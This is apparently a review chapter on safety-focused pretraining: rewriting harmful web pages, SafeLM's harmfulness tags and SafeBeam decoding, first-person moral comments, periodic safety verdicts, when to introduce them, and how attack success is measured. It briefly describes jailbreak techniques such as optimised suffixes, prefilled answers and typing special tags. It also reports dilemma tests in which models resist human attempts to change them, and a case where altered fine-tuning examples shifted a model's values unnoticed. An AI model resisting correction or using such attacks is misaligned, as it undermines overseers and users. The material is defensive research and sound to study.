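The SafeWeb formats are similar despite their different names. All of them are written for schoolchildren, and five of the seven prompts require a hopeful or reassuring ending. A history of a massacre and a page with mild swearing can therefore both end by encouraging readers to be kind. Much of this uniform moral tone comes from the prompts, so using a stronger model would not remove it.

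Rewriting models introduce repetitive phrasing. Niklaus and colleagues sampled 10,000 word problems written by Qwen 3 and found only 40 different openings, with 7,619 of the problems starting with the same ten characters. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call this repetition template collapse and argue that it makes the text less useful for training.

Asking for variety helps only partly. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) examined how models from three providers rewrote personal narratives. The models used fewer first-person pronouns and longer words, and they made the texts more formal and more alike. Oral-history transcripts changed the most. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models altered essays throughout even when asked to edit them in response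 to expert feedback. These studies measured style and not moral commentary, but they suggest that a podcast and a textbook chapter by the same model will sound more alike than real ones do.

There is evidence that variety matters more as training goes on. In *BeyondWeb*, datasets with a single style gave an early advantage that then levelled off, while a dataset with many formats kept improving the model. That result concerns general ability. For safety, some repetition could be useful, since a model may learn a refusal more reliably from many similar examples. But it could also learn to moralize whenever a sensitive subject comes up.

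Jiang (2025) is more optimistic in *Generative Data Refinement*, which also rewrites each document to remove private or toxic content. Jiang reports that the results match the diversity of web-scale data because each one starts from a different real document. That is a good argument for rewriting existing pages over inventing new ones, but it applies less well to SafeWeb, whose prompts specify the same audience for every page.

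Mixing original pages with rewritten ones can restore some of the lost variety. Niklaus and colleagues found that this worked better than using rewritten pages alone in all four formats they tested, with the score for tutorials rising from 12.3 to 14.3. SafeLM also trains on a mix, but its unaltered pages are those that scored 0, so they supply ordinary prose about gardening or astronomy and very little about crime or war.

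## Adding tags and moral commentary to the original text

Annotation keeps the full text of a harmful page in the training data and adds tags or moral commentary. An annotated copy of the Duluth postcard page would still give the town and the year, which are missing from the start of the rewritten version. The pensioner page would also keep the fraudster's advice, so the result depends on how the annotation changes what the model learns.

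The additions vary greatly in size. Maini and colleagues scatter a warning tag through unsafe pages. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, Minder and colleagues add one first-person moral comment to a page. Safety Reflection Pretraining, which Li and colleagues propose in *Beyond Safe Data*, adds a short verdict about every hundred words. The table shows invented versions of the pensioner page, with capitals in place of the special tokens.

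| Design | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness tags | "Lonely pensioners are the easiest (TAG) money there is. Make friends first, bring up the investment later, and (TAG) keep the family out of it." |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | "Lonely pensioners are the easiest money there is. Make friends first, (ASSISTANT MARKER) 'Easiest money' is a cold way to talk about lonely people, and I think befriending someone to profit from them is manipulation (3.4). bring up the investment later, and keep the family out of it." |
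| Safety Reflection Pretraining | "Lonely pensioners are the easiest money there is. Make friends first, bring up the investment later, and keep the family out of it. (UNSAFE: ILLEGAL ACTS) (END OF TEXT)" |

### Harmfulness tags

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried an early form of tagging in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They scored the training text and put a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. After training, they started the model's output with the "good" token so that it would continue with the kind of text that had followed that token in training. According to Maini and colleagues, this produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did in models of about 100 million parameters.

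SafeLM's training data has only one such token, a warning of potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions, only in unsafe pages, at a rate of 5% of the page's length, so an unsafe page of 1,000 tokens got about 50 copies. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

Because the positions are random, a tag gives no information about the sentence next to it. It can even come before the harmful passage, as Li and colleagues point out. It marks the page as a whole. A model that had learned the pattern perfectly would therefore give the tag a probability of about

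$$p(\tau \mid y) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe page} \mid y)$$

where $\tau$ is the tag and $y$ is the text so far. A developer can use this probability as a gauge of danger while the model is writing.

SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues built for SafeLM, does this. It modifies beam search, a standard way of generating text in which the software keeps several partial answers and extends them in parallel. With $k$ partial answers, each step works as follows:

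1. Extend each partial answer with each of its $N$ most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. Keep the $k$ most probable candidates from the other half.

Suppose $k$ is 2, $N$ is 3, and a user has asked how to approach a pensioner about an investment. The numbers are invented.

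| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the tag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offer friendship" | 20% | 1.4% | Discarded for its tag probability |
| "Hide the" | 18% | 1.9% | Discarded for its tag probability |
| "Offer advice" | 10% | 0.5% | Kept |
| "Hide fees" | 8% | 0.8% | Discarded for its tag probability |
| "Hide nothing" | 5% | 0.3% | Kept |
| "Offer proof" | 4% | 0.2% | Dropped as less probable |

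Ordinary beam search would have kept "Offer friendship" and "Hide the".

SafeBeam always discards half of the candidates, because it has no fixed limit for the tag probability. It therefore keeps harmful text when every candidate is harmful, and may discard the best wording when none is. The method also needs a prediction for each of the $k \times N$ candidates at every step, where ordinary beam search needs only $k$ predictions. It protects a model only when its operator uses it, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can use ordinary decoding instead.

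Comparing candidates with each other makes SafeBeam less sensitive to a side effect of random tags. In training, an unsafe page nearly always has a tag early on, since the chance that 100 tokens pass without one is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. A user's prompt contains no tags, and a perfect predictor would treat their absence as strong evidence that the text is safe. If the words alone suggested a 50% chance of an unsafe page, 100 tokens without a tag would lower that to about 0.6%. This would make it hard to set a fixed threshold for flagging unsafe text. Candidates of the same length all get the same adjustment, however, so their order stays the same.

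Real models only approximate this calculation. Maini and colleagues also mix some tagged answers into the instruction-tuning data, the example conversations used in post-training, so that the model keeps associating the tag with unsafe text.

Maini and colleagues also tested whether the tags need to be present during pretraining. They compared a model pretrained with the tags to one trained on them only during instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the model pretrained with tags and about 30% of the time against the other. They conclude that tags added late are brittle.

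The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of early tags. The 8% matches the result for the complete SafeLM recipe, which also includes rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons. Without tags, that recipe scored 20.0%, while ordinary pretraining scored 38.8%. If the 8% comes from the complete recipe, early tags removed about 12 percentage points and late tags about 9. Early tags still look better in proportion, since they cut the rate by more than half, compared with less than a quarter for late tags. Some of the improvement may also come from SafeBeam.

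### A moral comment in the first person

A tag can mark a page as unsafe but can't explain why. Minder and colleagues wanted the training data to include the explanation too, and to have it come from a single consistent character. They call this character a persona and its comments reflections. They first wrote a constitution for it, a list of 35 articles on dignity and rights, harm and safety, honesty, relationships, wellbeing, and governance. Article 3.4, for example, allows influencing people through evidence and argument but not by exploiting their psychological weaknesses.

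The comments come from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. It receives the constitution, some writing guidelines and the beginning of a page, and then follows these steps:

1. Look for themes from the constitution, such as violence, deception or self-harm.
2. Decide whether the text endorses the harm or only depicts or reports it.
3. List the relevant articles.
4. Write a comment that cites those articles by number, or one short sentence if nothing is at stake.

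The 0-to-5 safety scale doesn't distinguish, for example, a guide to fraud from a news report about fraud. The second step restores this distinction, so the comments on the two should differ in tone. The prompt also forbids summaries and requires each comment to respond to a specific detail of the page and to the values involved.

The software picks a random position for each comment. The probability rises steadily over the first fifth of the page and is constant after that. If it starts from zero, about 11% of the comments fall in the first fifth, where there is little text to respond to. The commenting model is given only the text before the chosen position. In the example above, the comment doesn't object to the advice to keep the family out of it, because that comes later. The model in training also predicts each token from only the preceding ones.

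Minder and colleagues put a special token before each comment to mark the change of speaker. In post-training, they begin the assistant's answers with the same token so that the assistant will adopt the values expressed in the comments. How well this works depends on the post-training data.

The comments take up very little of the training data. The main run used 51.4 million of them, with an average length of 53 tokens:

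$$51.4 \text{ million} \times 53 \approx 2.7 \text{ billion tokens}, \qquad \frac{2.7}{500} \approx 0.54\%$$

The unrounded average of 53.4 tokens gives a share of 0.55%, the figure Minder and colleagues report. An annotated page has about 1,000 tokens, so the comment makes up roughly a twentieth of what the model reads there, about the same share as SafeLM's tags in an unsafe page.

Writing the comments still took 13,000 GPU-hours, about twice the 6,300 needed to pretrain the 3-billion-parameter model on the commented text. But a company could use the same comments for several models, and the compute needed to write them doesn't rise with the size of the model being trained. For a much larger model, writing the comments would take a small part of the total compute.

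Six of the researchers reviewed 83 samples to check the quality of the comments. They used these reviews to adjust the instructions for a judge, the language model Kimi K2.5, until about 80% of its decisions to accept or reject a comment matched theirs. The judge then compared four candidate models on 5,000 pages. It accepted 95.4% of the comments from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B overall and about 91% of that model's comments on the most harmful pages. The other three models did worse, especially on harmful pages.

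These acceptance rates are probably too high. The team had already tuned each candidate's prompt to score well with the same judge, and the judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about one case in five. About a tenth of the comments also mention an invented fact about the persona, such as its name or university. Minder and colleagues had planned to test whether the model would learn these facts, but they abandoned the test and left the facts in.

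### A verdict after every hundred words

Li and colleagues add regular labels to the text instead of explanations. Their software divides each document into segments of up to about 100 words, joining neighbouring sentences and cutting up any that are too long. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier, then labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, such as violence. The software writes the label after the segment, between a pair of markers that other models use to enclose their reasoning.

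The token that normally marks the end of a document follows an unsafe verdict. A model trained on this text should learn to check its own output at regular intervals and stop when the check fails. The software keeps the remaining segments of the page in their original order, so the model still trains on them.

The same procedure applies to the example answers in post-training, except that each answer also begins with a verdict on the user's request. A model that labels the request unsafe can then stop before writing anything harmful. Each later verdict follows the segment it covers, so it comes too late to prevent that segment, and a hundred words is enough for all the advice on the pensioner page. An operator could hold back each segment until its verdict arrives, which would add a short delay.

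Safe segments also get a verdict, so the model can't learn that the markers themselves are a sign of danger, as they are in SafeLM's data, where only unsafe pages have tags. Because each verdict follows the text it refers to, the model can use it with ordinary decoding. According to Li and colleagues, SafeLM's tags are much less effective without SafeBeam.

The verdicts can only be as good as the classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, whose precision fell to 11.4% on real Polish user traffic in *Baszta*. English educational pages are a different kind of text, but unsafe passages are rare there too, so many of the unsafe verdicts may be false alarms. Each false alarm trains the language model to stop after a harmless passage. Minder and colleagues' commenting model can partly correct such errors.

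Practice in pretraining seems to make the verdicts more accurate. Li and colleagues compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had seen verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one that had seen them only in post-training. They tested both on material from four safety benchmarks, including harmful text from a larger model without safety training.

| Verdicts in training | Unsafe answers caught | Unsafe verdicts that were correct |
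|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 80.4% | 97.8% |
| Pretraining and post-training | 91.2% | 94.9% |

The model with early practice missed fewer than half as many unsafe answers but raised slightly more false alarms. In the artificial world of invented drugs, attacks that supply the start of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time when the harmful direction had only been deleted. Adding verdicts to the same data reduced the success rate to 7.6%.

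### Which tokens the model learns to write

The three designs also train the model to produce different parts of the annotated page. The loss mask $m_t$ marks these parts, with 1 for a token the model learns to predict and 0 for a token it only reads. The table includes two more runs by Minder and colleagues: their filtered baseline, in which the harmful pages stay in place but contribute nothing to the loss, and a version of their method with the same mask on harmful pages.

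| Design | Harmful page | Tag, comment or verdict | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness tags | 1 | 1 | None |
| Synthetic Persona Pretraining | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with harmful pages masked | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Filtered baseline | 0 | None | None |
| Safety Reflection Pretraining | 1 | 1 | 1 |

SafeBeam depends on the model's prediction of the tag, so the tag has to count towards the loss. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, the model has to open the check, give the verdict and end the text by itself, so it has to be trained on all of those tokens.

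Minder and colleagues mask the marker so that it doesn't count towards the loss. Otherwise, the model would learn to interrupt ordinary text at random to give its opinion. With the mask, it learns what to write after the marker but not when to insert it. The chat software supplies the marker at the start of each answer.

The rest of the page can't attend to the comment, and the later tokens keep the position numbers they would have had without it. For a page $D$ with a comment $R$ after token $i$, the loss therefore splits into two separate parts:

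$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(D_t \mid D_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \log p(R_j \mid D_{\le i}, a, R_{<j})$$

Here $a$ is the marker. The first sum is the loss on the page without annotation, so the model learns to write the fraudster's advice just as it would from the bare page, and it also learns to write the comment. Within the page, the comment can't make the rest of the advice less likely. Annotation can only change the model's behaviour through the weights that both tasks share, and later through the marker at the start of an answer.

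SafeLM's tags are in the context when the model predicts the text that follows them, so the model also learns that unsafe text tends to follow a tag. In principle, a user who could type the tag into a prompt could make the model more likely to produce such text, as the "bad" token would in Korbak and colleagues' models. An operator can prevent this by removing special tokens from user input.

### Changing the comments

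Minder and colleagues tested their design by changing one feature at a time. Each variant had 1.7 billion parameters, was trained on 100 billion tokens of text and went through the same post-training. The main measure was ConstitutionEval, a set of 678 multiple-choice questions about what to do in a given situation. Only one of the four options in each question agrees with the constitution, so guessing gives 25%. The standard design scored 37%, and a model trained without comments scored 26%.

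| Change to the standard design | Constitution test | Resistance to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Comments in the third person | Close to no comments | Slightly better than no comments |
| Summaries in place of moral comments | Close to no comments | Slightly better than no comments |
| Harmful pages masked | Close to no comments | Slightly better than no comments |
| Comments at the end of the page | Clearly below standard | Marginally below standard |
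| Comments on harmful pages only | Below standard | Below standard |
| Comments on benign pages only | Below standard | Below standard |
| Reasons for refusing in place of comments | Below standard | Below standard |

Summaries helped little on a test about the constitution, which counts against the simple explanation that the method works because any clean synthetic text would help. But this result is unsurprising, because the summaries never mention the constitution.

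Most of the benefit on the constitution test disappeared when the comments were in the third person, which is harder to explain. The commenting model wrote the first-person and third-person versions of each comment in the same response, with instructions to give them the same substance and citations, so only the voice should have differed. A model may learn values better from "I think this is manipulation" than from a description of what a reader might object to. Alternatively, the first-person comments may have worked better because they more closely resembled the post-training answers, which were also in the first person and cited the same articles. Minder and colleagues found elsewhere that their method depends on such a match. Testing third-person comments with third-person post-training would separate the two explanations.

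Comments at the end of the page may have done worse, even though they respond to the whole page, because a model easily learns their fixed position and gets no practice in judging a text halfway through.

The runs with comments on only harmful or only benign pages each dropped about half of the comments, so their weaker results could be due to the smaller number of comments as much as to the kind of page. A fair test would have kept the number constant. The runs also didn't cleanly separate harmful pages from benign ones, because most of the pages the classifier flagged as harmful were not harmful.

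The variants refused similar shares of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, between 13.6% and 17.2%, so extra refusals don't explain the differences in resistance to attacks. On a set of moral dilemmas in which one option is risky, the variant with reasons for refusing and the variant with comments at the end both scored better than the standard design. But at this size even the main recipes hardly differed on the dilemmas, with rates of risky choices between 62.7% and 67.0%.

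Small differences on the other measures are also hard to judge. With 678 questions, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The attack success rates of the five main recipes at this size, with and without comments, all lay between 13.9% and 19.4%. The margin of error doesn't include variation between training runs that start from different random weights. The gap between 37% and 26% is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the variants in between could easily change in a second run.

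### Masking the harmful page

The masked variant keeps the fraudster's advice in the model's input but trains the model to write only the criticism. This could have given developers the benefits of both annotation and deletion, but the model's score on the constitution test was close to that of a model trained without any comments.

This suggests that the comments work only if the model also learns to predict the text they refer to. To predict a page well, a model has to represent what the page is about and how it is likely to continue, and the comments may build on those representations. This fits Li, Chen and colleagues' finding that models with more toxic text in their training data formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity.

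The filtered baseline, which has the same mask on the same pages but no comments, scored 30% on the constitution test, so the loss of training text didn't lower the score by itself. The problem seems to be that comments on masked pages add very little.

Most of the flagged pages were false alarms, so the mask withheld mostly harmless text. The result is therefore not evidence that models need harmful text. Masking only pages with confirmed harm, or only the harmful sentences in them, might do better.

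The experiment also doesn't test the main reason for using a mask. Minder and colleagues measured how the masked model chose between options and how often attacks on it succeeded, but not whether masking made it worse at writing a working fraud script once its refusals were gone. A developer worried about dangerous knowledge might accept a lower score on the constitution test if masking made the model less capable of such tasks.

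In another of their runs, the model first had ordinary pretraining that included the harmful pages, unmasked and without comments. The pages appeared again with comments in midtraining, the last part of pretraining, but were masked so that the loss applied only to the comments. This model resisted attacks at least as well as the standard one but scored only 28% on the constitution test. It had already learned to predict the pages, so that alone isn't enough for a high score. Perhaps the model has to learn the page and the comment together. Minder and colleagues attribute the low score to the late arrival of the comments, but the run differs from the standard design in both masking and timing, and either could be responsible.

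## Deciding when the changed text enters training

Developers can mix rewritten or annotated pages into the data from the start of training, add them after the model has learned from ordinary text, or save them for midtraining. Adding the pages early gives the model more training on them, but adding them late makes revisions easier because developers can return to a saved copy of the model and repeat only the last part of training. The best choice depends on the kind of safety the developer wants and on what happens to the model afterwards.

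### Four schedules for SafeLM's data

Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. For three models, they added SafeLM's rewritten pages, refusal dialogues, moral lessons and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and used only safe text until then. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout. In the 20% run, the model would train on 120 billion tokens before any refusal dialogue based on the pensioner page could appear in its training data.

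The researchers tested the models as base models, after instruction tuning that included safety examples, and after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics. They also attacked the models with optimised suffixes, which are strings of tokens that software tunes until a particular model starts its answer with "Sure". Each test compared ordinary decoding, which samples from the ten most likely next tokens, with SafeBeam, which relies on the harmfulness tags.

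| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Optimised suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. Introducing the changed text early did little harm to helpfulness. Models trained on it early complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary decoding and refused slightly more of them under SafeBeam, and their benchmark scores didn't fall.

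Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, because safety lessons that arrive too early may teach it only shallow rules. SafeBeam, however, needs accurate predictions of the tag, which improve with practice. In support of this, they found that a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe text more cleanly using the internal activations of models that started early, especially when the data included tags. The need for practice doesn't explain why SafeBeam worked best against suffix attacks after a delay.

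### Timing or amount

An earlier start also exposes the model to more changed text. Training includes changed text for all 600 billion tokens with a 0% start, the last 480 billion with a 20% start and the last 240 billion with a 60% start. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this confound but point out that more changed text did not consistently make the models safer. Their argument is good for ordinary decoding, where the model with the most changed text was usually not the safest, but weak for SafeBeam, where the safest model in three of the four tests had also seen the most tags. With SafeBeam, a late start with more tags per page might have done as well.

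Later papers have cited the study as evidence that earlier interventions work better. Most of the SafeBeam results fit that description, but the study's other results do not.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, separated timing from amount by giving 135-million-parameter models exactly one pass through a collection of music text. They varied only how the text was split between pretraining and a separate post-training stage. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at predicting music text immediately after post-training. But after further training on chemistry, the models with more early exposure had retained more.

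Feng and colleagues explain the result with a simplified network of two linear layers, which learns the strongest patterns in its data and leaves the weakest near zero. Suppose that a pattern occurs only in music text and has strength $\beta$. If music makes up a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data, the pattern's effective strength is

$$\beta_{\text{eff}} = \alpha\beta$$

and the network learns it only if $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds some threshold. With an invented threshold of 0.1 and a $\beta$ of 20, a 1% share of music is enough, since $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$. Without any music in pretraining, the effective strength is zero. In this model, post-training can't create a missing pattern, so it adjusts patterns that music shares with other text. Chemistry training then overwrites the shared patterns but leaves the music-only pattern alone.

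The experiment used no safety data, and it measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they responded to harmful requests. It does show that timing can matter when the amount of data is fixed, and that a test right after post-training can miss the difference.

### Moral comments from the start or in midtraining

Minder and colleagues tested when to introduce their first-person moral comments, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. Two more models trained without comments, one on the ordinary data and the other with the harmful pages masked. All five then went through the same post-training. The first two models trained on the same set of comments, so the amount of commentary doesn't explain the differences between them, but the third trained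 on every comment twice.

Comments from the start of training clearly affected the model's values. The model trained with them scored 66.7% on the constitution test, against 55.2% for the ordinary model. Adding comments only during midtraining made little difference.

The researchers also tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training data had not targeted. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The model with early comments chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Its choices favoured truthfulness and justice most among 16 values, while those of models without early comments favoured learning and creativity.

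The exception was dilemmas about whether an AI system should resist human attempts to change it, where the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices. A developer who later finds a mistake in the constitution would need the model to accept a correction, so the better average doesn't show whether early comments are safe in this respect.

The advantage of early comments over midtraining comments was larger in the bigger experiment:

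| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | 4 points | 19 points |
| Higher score on the hardest third of the constitution test | 7 points | 14 points |
| Better resistance to attacks | No advantage | No advantage |

Model size and the amount of data rose together, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Each figure also comes from single training runs, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

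Adding comments in midtraining was enough for resistance to disguised harmful requests. All three models trained with comments resisted attacks better than the two without, and the two that read comments in midtraining did best. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent training on comments strengthens the refusals taught in post-training. In a preliminary blog post about the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the team had favoured the early start for resisting jailbreaks too. The full paper uses more attacks and finds that midtraining matches or slightly beats the early start at both sizes. Because the ranking changed with the choice of attacks, it is weak evidence for either schedule.

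The midtraining stage was also unusually long, at about 73,000 training steps compared with about 25,000 in the stage it replaced, because each annotated page had its own sequence, padded to full length. A shortage of steps therefore can't explain why midtraining failed to shift the model's values, but the additional steps might have helped the model resist attacks.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a more favourable result for a late start. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included artificial documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout chose the misaligned option in 13.2% of test scenarios. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of base-model training, with about a tenth as many tokens of them, chose it in 15.2%.

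The two results may differ because the training texts differ. Tice and colleagues wrote many of their documents to match particular test questions, and each document shows an AI system making the right choice. A comment on the pensioner page contains no such demonstration. The model has to apply a judgement about fraud to a decision about drug trials, which may take longer to learn.

### Why post-training has to match

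At the end of pretraining, early comments had little detectable effect on the model's answers. The 3-billion-parameter model with comments from the start scored 52.1% on the constitution test, and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could be chance. Their rates of risky choices in the dilemmas differed by 2.8 points. Post-training widened the gaps to 11.5 points on the constitution test and 18.2 points in the dilemmas.

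This happened only with suitable example answers. Minder and colleagues had the model that wrote the pretraining comments also write answers to 300,000 user requests, a tenth of them related to safety. Like the comments, these answers were in the first person and cited articles of the constitution. For comparison, they used the same requests with their original answers, which came from standard post-training datasets and had a different style.

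When post-training used the original answers, the early comments no longer gave the model a large advantage in the dilemmas. The model with both early and midtraining comments had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 39%, compared with 12% after post-training on the matching answers. Using the same special marker before comments and answers had only a small effect, so the style and content of the answers mattered more than the marker. But the matching answers also improved the models without comments, so part of the benefit comes from better post-training examples.

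Another experiment tested whether the assistant could acquire values from pretraining alone. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it, then asked the models questions that called for it. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of the normal rate on average. The ordinary model never did, because it had no chance to learn the article's number. The 21% shows that the model retained something from the comments, but most of the citations disappeared, and a model can cite an article without acting on it.

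The chat format still matters after training. When the researchers replaced it with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels at test time, refusals broke down in all five models, and those trained with comments lost the most resistance. Their answers about values hardly changed. An operator who puts such a model into new chat software should therefore retest its refusals.

Post-training can also override earlier lessons when its examples contradict them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world and models of up to 110 billion parameters, much larger than those in the experiments on harmful text. The model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter of rules or maximise profit. The researchers gave the largest model 190 million tokens about the charter in midtraining, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples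 in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Changing 164 of those examples (2%) to favour profit cut this to 13%. The model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

Baines and colleagues also found that rules from midtraining carried over only partly when post-training left them out. When post-training included perfect examples of five rules, midtraining on all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. They did not test text introduced at the start of pretraining, which might be harder to override. Until someone tests this, developers can't rely on early comments to make up for careless post-training.

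### Further training on chemistry

Minder and colleagues then trained their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. They tested the models on JBB-direct, a set of 100 plain harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful. The attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Including comments from the start of training gave no clear protection. In contrast, Maini and colleagues report that SafeLM stayed much safer than an ordinary model after fine-tuning on mathematics.

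The models' values held up better than their refusals. Every model did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those with early comments still did better than the others. The researchers had to reword the constitution test for these runs because the chemistry training had left the models less able to reply with a single letter.

Replay, which means mixing some earlier training data into the new data, largely solved the problem. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, brought the ASR back to about 2% in all the models and restored most of what they had lost on values. Replay worked equally well for models that had never read a comment, so it is a better-supported remedy for lost refusals than an earlier start.

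This protection depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues protected their model, which writes regular safety verdicts, by mixing about 30 post-training examples into the new data and opening each answer with the marker that starts a verdict. Removing the two measures raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can require both measures, but it can't impose them on someone who has downloaded the weights.

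### Choosing a start

A developer who wants the model to apply its values in unfamiliar situations should add moral comments from the start and write the post-training answers in the same style. Repeating the comments in midtraining is worthwhile if the model also has to resist disguised requests. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment, this repetition took about 1,900 GPU-hours, but much of that time was used to process padding, which a more efficient set-up would avoid.

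If resistance to such requests is the only aim, midtraining is the sensible place to start. It works on an existing base model, and the developer can correct a bad batch of comments without repeating all of pretraining. The post-training data should also include some safety examples. Minder and colleagues found that adding them made attacks much less successful, though raising their share above 5% of the post-training data brought only modest further gains.

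The best time to introduce SafeLM's mixture of rewritten pages, refusals and tags depends on the decoding method. If an operator will always use SafeBeam, the tags should be in the data from the start, unless optimised suffixes are the main threat. With ordinary decoding, it is probably better to wait until about 20% of the way through pretraining, although the evidence comes from one study of one model size.

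Developers of much larger models have less evidence about when to introduce the changed text. Li and colleagues suggest that such models might need verdicts only in a later part of pretraining because, among models that learned the verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at judging safety. They have not tested this schedule, and Minder and colleagues' results for values are evidence against it. A trial at 1.7 billion parameters would not settle whether it works for larger models, because early comments hardly changed the choices that models of that size made in moral dilemmas.

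## Testing whether the model behaves safely

Researchers test a model's safety by giving it harmful requests, having a classifier or another language model grade the answers, and reporting the attack success rate (ASR). SafeLM does much better than a model pretrained normally in the same experiment. But the rewritten pages account for only a small part of the improvement, and other researchers have gotten past SafeLM's refusals with stronger attacks.

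### Three points in training

A base model continues text instead of answering requests, so Maini and colleagues turned harmful requests into unfinished texts and measured how often a model completed them harmfully. An invented example is "The easiest way to get at a lonely pensioner's savings is", which a model could complete with advice or with a warning.

They then gave every model the same post-training, in which about a tenth of the examples taught refusal, and tested the models on four public sets of harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned them on school mathematics and repeated the test.

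| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After post-training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The models would have seemed equally safe to anyone who tested them only after post-training. But the middle row is imprecise. Maini and colleagues also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, which implies that it started at about 10%.

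Rates from different papers are hard to compare, even when the test is the same. Li and colleagues gave the unfinished texts to their own ordinary base model, which completed 9.9% of them harmfully. That is a lower rate than SafeLM's in the original test. Their model with regular safety verdicts completed 2.9% harmfully. All these models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained largely on educational web pages, but the data mix and the length of training differed.

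### What counts as a successful attack

Studies differ in how they grade answers that discuss a harmful subject without helping anyone do harm. Suppose a user asks for a script for defrauding a pensioner, and the model explains how such frauds work and how to spot them. Li and colleagues told their grader to mark an answer as harmful if it engages with the request and doesn't firmly refuse it. Minder and colleagues told theirs to count only practical help towards the harmful goal, so the same answer would pass as safe. This matters for models trained on rewritten pages, because those pages teach them to write this kind of explanation.

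A simpler method is to search each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every answer without one as a successful attack. Li and colleagues report this non-refusal rate alongside the grader's verdict, because small models often produce text that neither refuses a harmful request nor helps with it. When they attacked their ordinary model with optimised suffixes, it failed to refuse 89.9% of the requests in one set but gave unsafe answers to only 21.2%. On another set, unsafe answers slightly outnumbered non-refusals, because a model can apologise and then help.

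The number of attempts matters as well. Minder and colleagues sampled five answers to most requests and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $q$ each time, independently of its other answers, the measured rate is

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

A model that complies 5% of the time would score about 23%. This is a sensible measure if an attacker can keep trying, but it makes a model look much worse than a test with one answer per request does.

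Minder and colleagues also averaged over eight kinds of test, which varied widely in strength. Across their five 3-billion-parameter models, plain requests from one set and requests wrapped in role-play succeeded less than 1% of the time. An attack in which another language model keeps revising the request succeeded 45% of the time. A developer could halve or double the average by choosing different attacks, without changing the model.

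### SafeLM's improvement, one addition at a time

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models to find out which parts of their recipe mattered. From the third model on, they trained each model on one more kind of data than the one before. They measured all the rates below after fine-tuning the models on mathematics.

| Training data | ASR | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | – |
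| Only pages with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages (scores 1 to 3) | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues (scores 4 and 5) | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% | −11.6 |

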